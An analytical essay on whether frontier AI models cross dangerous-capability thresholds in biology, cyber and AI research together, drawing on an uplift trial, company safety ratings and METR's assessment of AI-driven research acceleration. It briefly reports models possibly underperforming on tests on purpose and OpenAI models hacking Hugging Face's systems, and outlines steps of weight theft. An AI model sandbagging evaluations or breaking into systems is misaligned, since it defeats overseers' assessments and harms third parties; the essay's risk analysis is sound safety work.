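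The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders, neither of which had authority over the design.

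Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

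The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Among participants who attended nearly every session, that gap was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step with AI than without. The pooled estimate from a statistical model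 of all the tasks was that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Righetti's threshold is a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of graduates who succeed. (Righetti also co-authored the trial.) The trial's completion counts imply that AI raised the success rate by at most about 7 points, at the 95% confidence level, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Models from mid-2025 probably fell short of the threshold, at least for beginners with eight weeks to spend.

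The trial only partly supports the idea of separate obstacles. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, since it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people usually learn from a mentor. But more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Assembling the DNA caused more trouble, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for that step. Those were mistakes of analysis, which a more capable model could avoid even if users' manual skills did not improve.

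The participants also struggled to get useful help. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model. People with AI lost confidence in it between weeks two and eight, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models.

The trial tested mid-2025 models used by beginners with four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do, and they did not test models connected to specialised software or automated equipment. Several generations of models have appeared since. The trial shows that models can score highly on biology exams yet have little or no visible effect on lab work, but it cannot show how long that gap will last.

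### Models trained for one domain

OpenAI's specialised models provide a rough natural experiment. If a single underlying ability determines performance in every domain, extra biology training should also make a model better at hacking.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5, from June 2026, is the closest thing to a clean test of this view. OpenAI made it by further training its general model, GPT-5.5, on data for life sciences research. The score on a test of real laboratory procedures rose from 55.8% to 63.2%, while OpenAI found the new model's cyber capability to be at or below the level of GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not retest the model for AI R&D because it reasoned that the extra data was unrelated to that domain. Instead, it kept GPT-5.5's rating, which was below High. OpenAI therefore assumed that the life sciences training had not raised AI R&D capability, as it had found for cyber.

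The extra training did not help everywhere even within biology. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test for dangerous biological capability except virology troubleshooting. OpenAI had not trained the model on virology or on creating biological threats. On those subjects it did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, which had no special biology training but could use roughly ten times as much computation on each answer. The small amount of specialised training seems to have helped mainly on the subjects it covered, while more thinking time helped across subjects.

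This is decent evidence that a company can improve one domain without improving the others. It is weaker evidence about where the abilities originally came from, because a shared ability could have formed during GPT-5.5's earlier and much larger stage of training.

GPT-6 Cyber is less useful for this purpose because the figures that ETV Bharat gives are for cyber tasks. They show how much the training improved cyber performance, but not whether biology performance changed too. On a test of finding weaknesses in websites, GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3% and GPT-6 Astra, the general model it is built on, scored 32%. Astra refused every task on another test, so that comparison reflects permissions rather than skill. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical in the cyber domain. OpenAI's *Safety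 overview* had already given Astra that rating, so the added training raised scores without crossing a new threshold.

GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology that OpenAI released in October 2026, is rated Critical in cyber but only High in biology. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as Astra and no additional training, so its cyber rating is Astra's. OpenAI changed which questions it answers and who may use it.

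On a set of questions about biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% correctly and Astra 63.3%, although the two have identical weights. Most of the difference presumably comes from refusals, since Astra declined 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 declined 9.4%. A model can therefore appear weaker in biology than in cyber because its developer made it more cautious about biology. OpenAI tries to correct for this by also calculating a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

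The comparison with the previous generation counts against the view that the domains are separate. GPT-Rosalind-6, with no biology training beyond Astra's own, beat the specially trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on all three of the life sciences tests that Infobae lists. It scored 49.6% against 28.9% in medicinal chemistry, 37.7% against 16.7% in genomic data analysis, and 61.3% against 44.0% on tasks from working scientists. One generation of general progress improved performance more than the earlier specialised training did, unless OpenAI included the older model's biology data in Astra's training, in which case some of the gain could still come from specialisation.

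General progress does not always raise capabilities equally across domains. The GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, are OpenAI's most capable yet in cyber, but their biology results barely changed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz notes that biology scores fell slightly on the tests for the High threshold and had a small net gain on those for Critical. Mowshowitz also worries that the models may be underperforming on purpose, since they show more signs of recognising tests than their predecessor did. If they are, part of the difference between the cyber and biology results would reflect how the models behave when tested.

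### Ability and willingness

A model that is equally capable in every domain may still be more willing to do harm in some than in others. PropensityBench, a benchmark of whether models misuse dangerous tools, found that their willingness was largely unrelated to their general capability. This doesn't make threshold crossings less correlated, because capability thresholds concern what a model can do, but it matters for what happens after a crossing, especially when a model acts as an agent and chooses its own methods. Developers cannot infer how willing a model is to do harm from its general capability score, so they have to test willingness separately.

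### Agents that remove several obstacles at once

People who expect crossings to cluster can reasonably reply that one system could lower many different obstacles. Of Righetti's three barriers, identifying a dangerous virus and planning an attack are largely intellectual work, and so is much of the troubleshooting in a laboratory. An agent that can read the literature, analyse data, keep track of a long project and explain what went wrong would help with all of these, for the same reasons it would help with a long cyber operation. The results of the trial by Hong and colleagues fit this to some extent, since the AI group had a small lead at nearly every step.

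General models have also begun to take on work once done by specialised tools. In 2025 Ho and Berg suggested that language models mostly spread existing knowledge, while dedicated biological design software had more influence on how bad the worst outcomes could be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that its general models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. Making a protein bind to a target is far from making a weapon, but it is a biological skill that one might have expected to require a specialised system.

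The protection offered by the remaining physical obstacles depends on who is using the model. A beginner lacks both knowledge and practice, so better advice removes only some of the difficulty. A trained scientist with a laboratory already has the equipment and practical skill, and may lack only the knowledge or the plan. Physical obstacles are therefore more reassuring about OpenAI's High threshold in biology, which concerns novices, than about the part of its Critical threshold that concerns experts.

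These obstacles may not last for novices either. Hong and colleagues note that their trial did not cover tools that automate laboratory work. If such tools became widely available, a general agent could plan experiments and have machines carry them out, and biology would become more like cyber, with quicker feedback and cheaper attempts. How soon that happens depends on the cost of the equipment and who controls access to it, which neither general benchmarks nor cyber evaluations measure.

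## The view that one crossing helps to cause the next

Even if each domain has its own obstacles, one crossing, or the harm that follows it, could make the next more likely in four main ways. A model that is good at AI research could speed up the development of models that are dangerous in other domains. An agent that is good at coding could use the same skill to run biological design software. A model that is good at hacking could help someone steal a model that is dangerous in every domain. And an attack in one domain could weaken the defences against another.

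Faster research and coding skill change what models can do, so a developer can look for their effects by testing its next model. Theft changes who can use a model, and weakened defences change how much damage they can do with it. A capability test can't detect either change, because the model itself hasn't changed. In Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm, a more capable model mainly raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, a stolen model raises the number of attempts, and weakened defences raise the damage from each success.

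### Faster AI research

For AI research to bring forward a biological crossing, a model has to do useful research work, that work has to speed up the developer's overall progress, and the faster progress has to extend to the abilities the biological threshold depends on.

There are plenty of examples of models doing useful work on AI development. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) describes how the company used early versions of a coding model to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. Researchers also had it propose fixes during training and build software for comparing its behaviour with that of earlier models. OpenAI reports a powerful acceleration, but it gives only examples and no measurement of how long the work would have taken without the model.

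OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) still rated the model below High for AI self-improvement, while treating it as High in biology and, as a precaution, in cyber. A model can therefore help to build its successors well before it reaches an AI R&D threshold. If AI research helped to cause OpenAI's biological and cyber crossings, it did so gradually and from below the threshold, so a company that waited for the AI R&D crossing as its warning would have acted too late.

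In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking the share of AI R&D that AI performs, alongside how well humans oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. It rates AI's contribution on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with full autonomy. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human oversees it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached full autonomy in any area.

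This share doesn't measure how much faster research went. If the work that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, the total would fall to 74% of the original time, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because people still have to supervise the work, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest. The 26% also doesn't show how important the tasks were, or whether the results made any model better at biology or hacking. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements, and that having AI systems judge AI work is risky.

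Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

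The best evidence on overall speed comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October 2026. METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also considered evidence beyond the index and estimates a rate of about two times, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

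| Measure at Anthropic | Result | What it leaves out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI R&D work that Claude leads | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | how much faster the work goes | Business Today |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | quality and importance of the code | Anthropic |
| Staff estimates of their own output, compared with having no AI | about 4 times in March 2026, 12 times in October | progress of the company as a whole | Anthropic, The Indian Express |
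| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | about 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | choosing what to research | Anthropic |
| Growth of capability scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate | tasks that are hard to check | The Indian Express |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

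In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the 80% is too high. Researchers need compute to run experiments as well as to train the final model, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45. L is research labour, human or AI, and C is research compute. Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. After allowing for the extra research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

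The disagreement affects how far AI could have brought other crossings forward. At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings as much progress as 1.9 years did before. If AI caused 80% of the speedup throughout that year, the same progress without AI would have taken about 1.6 years, so a crossing in October 2026 came about seven months early. If AI caused half, it came a little under four months early. Both figures are probably too high, because METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. But if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused part of the compute's effect.

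Faster progress would also bring crossings in all domains closer together in time, even if the abilities behind them were no more closely related than before. Thresholds that are almost two years apart at the pace Ho and colleagues estimated would be eleven months apart at double that pace.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that faster progress in general means faster progress in a particular misuse domain. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that the estimate may exaggerate the real improvement. Such tasks are common in hacking and rare in laboratory work. A new generation of models can also advance much more in one domain than in another, as happened when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models improved in cyber while their biology results barely changed. Acceleration may therefore bring cyber crossings forward by months and biological ones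 by much less.

Anthropic's models may soon provide a clearer test of this view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI R&D. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further after the October assessment and said that Anthropic seems to have passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. If Cotra is right, and AI R&D drives the other domains, the biological capability of Anthropic's models should now be rising faster than before late 2025. Repeating the same biology tests on successive models would show whether it is.

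### Coding skill and biological design

Biologists do much of their design and analysis with software. Using it involves installing programs, preparing data, choosing settings and dealing with errors, all of which coding agents routinely do. Better coding agents could therefore help people use specialised biological tools that they could not operate before. For this to cause harm, the agent would also have to choose the right tasks for the tools and identify good results, and someone would have to turn the design into a working physical product.

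Skill at operating software can rise together with skill at hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% on a test of using a desktop computer, up from 38.2% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 77.6% on hacking challenges, up from 67.4%. But it's unclear whether the better computer skills caused the better hacking, because GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI had trained directly to find software flaws. A large gain in coding and computer use also needn't bring a gain in other kinds of expertise. On a test of professional knowledge work across 44 occupations, OpenAI reports 70.9% for both GPT-5.3-Codex and the general model GPT-5.2.

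In the most relevant biological result, OpenAI's GPT-6 models designed proteins, partly by writing code. This is evidence that coding can help produce a physical result, at least when the purpose is harmless and professional scientists do the laboratory work. It doesn't show how much of the success came from coding skill and how much from knowledge of proteins.

It is also unclear whether this is a cascade. If training in coding makes a model better at both hacking and biological design, coding skill is a common cause of both crossings, and the cyber crossing does nothing to bring about the biological one. In that case, a developer who responded to the cyber crossing by blocking every hacking request would not stop the same agent from running a protein-design program.

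OpenAI's specialised models could help to separate these explanations. Extra biology training left GPT-Rosalind-5.5 no better at hacking than the model it came from. The reverse experiment would compare how well GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra use biological software. If GPT-6 Cyber did better, it would mean that cyber training improves biological design ability. Without that comparison, this remains the least well-tested of the four mechanisms.

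The danger of a coding agent depends partly on what biological software exists for it to use. A new design program could raise the biological ability of an agent that its developer tested and released a year earlier, without any change to the agent. Developers who test a model only once, or without specialist tools, could miss such a crossing.

This view is probably weakest at the step from a design to a working product. A coding agent can produce and compare many designs with little effort, but somebody still has to make them and find out which ones work. If the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues had used agents connected to design software, the agents would have helped them mainly with the analysis and much less with growing cells.

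### Stolen weights

A cyber crossing that makes model theft easier raises the risk in every domain where the stolen model is capable, because a thief can remove all of its safeguards.

To steal and use a model's weights, an attacker has to obtain another model that is good at hacking, get past that model's safeguards, break into the developer's systems, copy the weights without being stopped, and find enough hardware to run them. The model that helps with the break-in will usually be weaker than the one the attacker wants, because developers keep their best models under the tightest control. Hacking ability that is widely available today therefore mainly threatens the next generation of models, whose weights companies are now training.

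The standard analysis of weight security is a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, which defines five security levels and estimates how feasible each kind of attack on a developer would be for each kind of attacker. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which counts 38 distinct kinds of attack and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.

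Going by those estimates, AI would make the most difference to less capable attackers. A state with a large hacking agency already has much of the skill that a model could provide. A criminal group may not, so a capable model could let it attempt attacks that were previously beyond it. A developer that built its security to withstand criminals could then face criminals who perform like a more capable class of attacker. The RAND estimates date from 2024, before models could carry out long attacks unaided, so those for the lower categories most need revision.

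Some kinds of theft depend much less on hacking. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. Know-how is harder to lock away than weights, which are a single digital object, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The paper warns that such leaks could lower barriers to dangerous capabilities. A thief who obtained only know-how would still need the compute to train a model, but could apply it to every model trained afterwards.

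There is now direct evidence that models can break into real AI companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But Hugging Face is a much more open target than the systems where OpenAI and Anthropic store the weights of unreleased models. Breaking into the developer and getting the weights out is still the weakest step in this mechanism, and developers can make it harder.

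### Weights released openly

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without having to steal them. This exposes all misuse domains together because a model's abilities are not stored separately. A developer cannot publish the model's ability to write software while withholding its knowledge of virology, although it can try to leave dangerous material out of the training data.

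Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which differ only in their safeguards, illustrate how much depends on controlling access. According to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, a 2026 newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5's restrictions cover security, biology, chemistry, copying the model's capabilities and building advanced AI. Because these separate policies all apply to one model, someone who held its weights could avoid all of them at once.

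Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a number that depends on how a developer releases its model. The number is 1 for access through a public online service and lower for access limited to vetted users. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because people can copy them, train them further, remove their safety layers and build them into autonomous tools. The simplest version of the risk model uses the same number for every domain, so open release would raise expected harm by the same proportion in each. Varying the number by domain would be more realistic, since a beginner who downloads a model still lacks the laboratory that some kinds of misuse require.

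An open release also separates the date of a crossing from the date when harm becomes possible. Suppose a company's model crosses a biological threshold in January and a cyber threshold in June, and the company keeps it behind filters until it publishes the weights in December. The crossings are five months apart, but the public gains unfiltered access to both abilities on the same day. The company can't reverse the release if it discovers a third dangerous ability the following year.

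Open models may also be more capable in one domain than their general rankings suggest. In Liu and colleagues' hacking tests, for example, a small open model beat Grok 4. The fact that only closed models have crossed a cyber threshold therefore provides limited protection if open models improve quickly in cyber.

### Harm that weakens other defences

An attack can also make a society more vulnerable to a different kind of attack. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals across England. If an attacker started a disease outbreak while a cyberattack had shut down laboratories and patient records, doctors might notice the outbreak later and treat fewer people. The outbreak would then do more damage, even if neither attack involved a more capable model than before.

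Cyberattacks can disrupt health services. The weak point in the argument that this would worsen outbreaks is that the two would have to coincide. Suppose that cyberattacks badly impair a country's health service for three weeks in an average year, and that an outbreak starting in those weeks would be 50% more harmful. An outbreak that begins at a random time has about a 6% chance of falling in that period, so the cyberattacks raise the expected harm from outbreaks by only about 3%. An attacker who planned the two together would get the full 50% increase, but would need the means to do both.

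This effect could enter Righetti's model of engineered epidemics through the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about 20%, or through the number of deaths if it does. If disruption to the health service raised that chance to 30%, expected deaths would rise by half, even though the number of people capable of making the virus stayed the same. Anterola and colleagues' main cyber calculation would not capture this effect, because it holds the damage from each successful attack fixed.

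Defenders' growing use of AI could create another version of the same problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures and cascading security failures among the dangers of many AI agents interacting. If hospitals, laboratories and emergency services all relied on similar agents, a single flaw could disable several defences at once. Hammond and colleagues point out that errors that are tolerable in one system can compound across a network. They are writing about networks of agents in general, and they present this concern more as a direction for research than as an established risk to public health.

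### Bottlenecks and defenders

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that any of these effects would accelerate out of control. Research needs more than fast coding, and Anthropic itself says that the need for human review and for judgement in choosing worthwhile problems, along with shortages of chips and energy, could hold progress back. In one of its experiments, Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap on an open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But humans had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

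Estimates of how much these bottlenecks matter vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, guesses that making research labour about five times faster would double the pace of AI progress. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project implied a figure closer to eight. Anthropic said that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which implied a figure of about forty. If the lowest figure is right, a strong coding agent is enough to double the pace of progress, but if the highest is right, the pace would barely change until AI had taken over most of the research.

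The lower figures have so far matched events better. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

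Another reply is that defenders get the same tools. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access, and committed $10 million in credits for security work. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks of defensive use. But someone still has to patch them, and Anthropic believes that patching has replaced discovery as the bottleneck in cyber defence. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, so equal access to AI doesn't guarantee equal benefit. Faster AI research could likewise produce better safeguards, but only if developers devote resources to them. Business Today reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI R&D went to safety work, or about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out.

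Nobody has documented a complete cascade by any of these mechanisms. Anthropic's research has accelerated, but there is no published evidence that the acceleration caused a model to cross a biological threshold. OpenAI's models have broken into another AI company, but no one has shown that a thief used AI to steal a frontier model and then misused the stolen model in a second domain. For AI research, the lack of a complete case is only modestly reassuring, because METR dates the acceleration to October 2025 and any effects on later models would take time to appear.

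## The order in which models crossed thresholds in 2025 and 2026

The three views lead to different expectations about the order of crossings. If one general ability drives every domain, models should cross thresholds in order of difficulty, and a model that gets much better in one domain should also get better in the others. If each domain has its own obstacles, one ability can improve quickly while another barely improves. If one crossing helps cause another, it has to happen before the other.

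OpenAI's record is the best one to check this against because the company rates each major model in the same three areas and publishes the ratings in a system card, a safety report released with the model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different thresholds, and their records are less complete.

### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. Its main models have had that rating since then, and the other two ratings changed later.

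| System card | Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High | below High | below High |
| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | High | below High | below High |
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | High | below High | below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | High, as a precaution | below High |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | below High |
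| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High | Critical | below High |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | High | Critical | below High |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | High |

OpenAI first rated a model High in cyber nearly seven months after it first did so in biology. It first rated a model Critical in cyber about seven months later, and High in AI self-improvement two and a half months after that. It has not rated any of these models Critical in biology or AI self-improvement.

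In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI predicted that models would reach High in cyber in the near future, and it repeated this a month later in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to reach that level, seven weeks after the addendum. The reason OpenAI gave for its prediction was that capability was rising quickly, not that its models had already crossed the biological threshold.

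The dates in the table are publication dates, and a model may reach a threshold well before its system card appears. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at High for AI self-improvement that OpenAI has released externally, but an internal model may have got there earlier. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, so at least one model from the autumn is missing from the table. Mowshowitz had expected the AI self-improvement crossing and praises OpenAI for admitting it. The praise is fair, but it also shows how much the record depends on the company's candour.

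OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol, whose ratings differ in only one column of the table. Sol scored within half a point of Astra on at least one coding benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra may be only slightly better at AI research, with the threshold happening to fall between the two models, or it may be much better at something that coding tests miss. In either case, nobody could have predicted the different ratings from that coding score.

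### Crossings declared as a precaution

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, which covered professional-level hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI regards passing them as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating in cyber, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an attack, and it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High.

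On two of these tests, GPT-5.3-Codex was barely better than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had kept below High in December for lack of consistency. The two models did equally well on the puzzles when they had twelve tries at each. The score on the web applications rose from 87% to 90%, a gain of about one task, since OpenAI ran only 34. The new rating in February therefore needn't reflect a sudden jump in ability. The model met the last of several criteria, so OpenAI no longer had grounds to keep it below High.

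The biological rating is still a precaution more than a year after OpenAI first applied it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with expert scientists on four tests of laboratory know-how. Astra passed three, including a virology troubleshooting test on which it scored 56%, above the 31% needed to pass. It failed the fourth, which involves correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, with a score of 41% when it needed 54%. OpenAI suspects that scores on two of the four tests are too close to the ceiling to be informative, and it accepts that further laboratory trials could overturn the rating.

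The Critical cyber rating also began as a precaution. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra had. OpenAI's experts had given the model a widely used browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. After 29 hours it had a working exploit for the browser, though only against a version that lacked some protections. Adapting it to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

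OpenAI had much weaker evidence for its first biological crossing than for the Critical cyber crossing. Models learned to pass written biology tests early, and a precautionary rating requires little more than that. This probably explains why biology came first at OpenAI, although people who stress the separate obstacles in each domain usually consider biology harder.

Precautionary ratings can also make crossings cluster. If models saturate the tests in several domains at around the same time, the company loses its grounds for ruling out danger in each of them. At OpenAI, the same Safety Advisory Group and leadership also review the evidence and make the decisions for every domain. If they became more cautious, OpenAI could declare more crossings in all of them without any change in the models.

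### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic strengthened its biological safeguards two months before OpenAI first rated a model High, and both companies acted as a precaution. Google DeepMind publishes alerts when a model is getting close to a threshold.

| Date | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic applies stronger biological safeguards as a precaution |
| By June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind reports a cyber alert |
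| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google DeepMind reports an alert for biological, chemical and similar weapons |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic restricts access because of the model's hacking ability |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic treats the model as past its threshold for non-novel biological and chemical weapons |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic judges that the model has not crossed its threshold for novel ones |

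Anthropic had no cyber threshold when it restricted Mythos Preview, having dropped cyber from its policy two months earlier. The restriction still had much the same effect as a threshold crossing. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likens OpenAI's cautious release of Astra to it. If the Mythos restriction counts as a crossing, Anthropic went from biology to cyber in eleven months, while OpenAI took seven months to do so at its High level.

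At Google DeepMind, the cyber alert came first. These dates are not directly comparable with the others, because an alert comes before the threshold itself. But the leading models of mid-2025 were fairly similar in general ability, so the reversal suggests that the order depends a good deal on where each company sets its thresholds and which tests it uses.

Anthropic and OpenAI crossed their biological thresholds within two months of each other, which suggests a common cause. The two companies were training similar kinds of models and using overlapping tests. OpenAI may also have found it harder to avoid declaring a crossing after Anthropic had declared one, in which case Anthropic's decision contributed to OpenAI's without changing any model's ability.

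### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's strongest public model. OpenAI had rated Sol High in both cyber and biology, and found that it could discover flaws and produce parts of exploits but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target unaided. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cyber and High in biology. These ratings are too coarse to show how far each ability moved, so comparing scores is more informative.

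The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that announced the model. A ten-point gain means more near the top of a scale than in the middle, so the last column shows how much the odds of success rose, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On SRE-Bench, for example, the odds rose from about 1.3 to 7.3.

| Test | Kind of work | Sol | Astra | Odds multiplied by |
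|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | exploiting known browser flaws | 78.5% | 100% | cannot be calculated |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | exploiting recent browser flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% | 11 |
| SRE-Bench | analysing programs without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 |
| ExploitGym | exploiting known flaws in many programs | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 |
| GeneBench Pro | genomic data analysis | 32.3% | 37.1% | 1.2 |
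| MedChemBench | medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% | 1.1 |
| LifeSciBench | life sciences research tasks | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1.0 |

Every cyber score rose more than any life sciences score. The largest contrast is between the recent browser flaws, where the odds of success rose elevenfold, and LifeSciBench, where the change is too small to be meaningful.

Neither ExploitBench nor LifeSciBench can show that a model has crossed a threshold. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the part of a browser that runs a web page's code. The model receives a description of each flaw and the change that fixed it, and earns partial credit for progress towards a working exploit. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires much more. OpenAI used ExploitBench as evidence for its cyber rating, but did not use LifeSciBench for its biological rating.

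Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench also likely overstates its ability. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then succeeded by using a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built the newer version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scores much lower on it, but its lead over Sol is clearer.

Astra refuses more biology questions than earlier models did, which could have hidden progress in biology. But refusals probably hide little on LifeSciBench, because GPT-Rosalind-6, the less cautious version of Astra, scored only one point higher on what appears to be the same test. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had scored much lower, so much of the year's progress on this test may have come one generation earlier, between GPT-5.5 and Sol, when OpenAI's cyber rating stayed at High.

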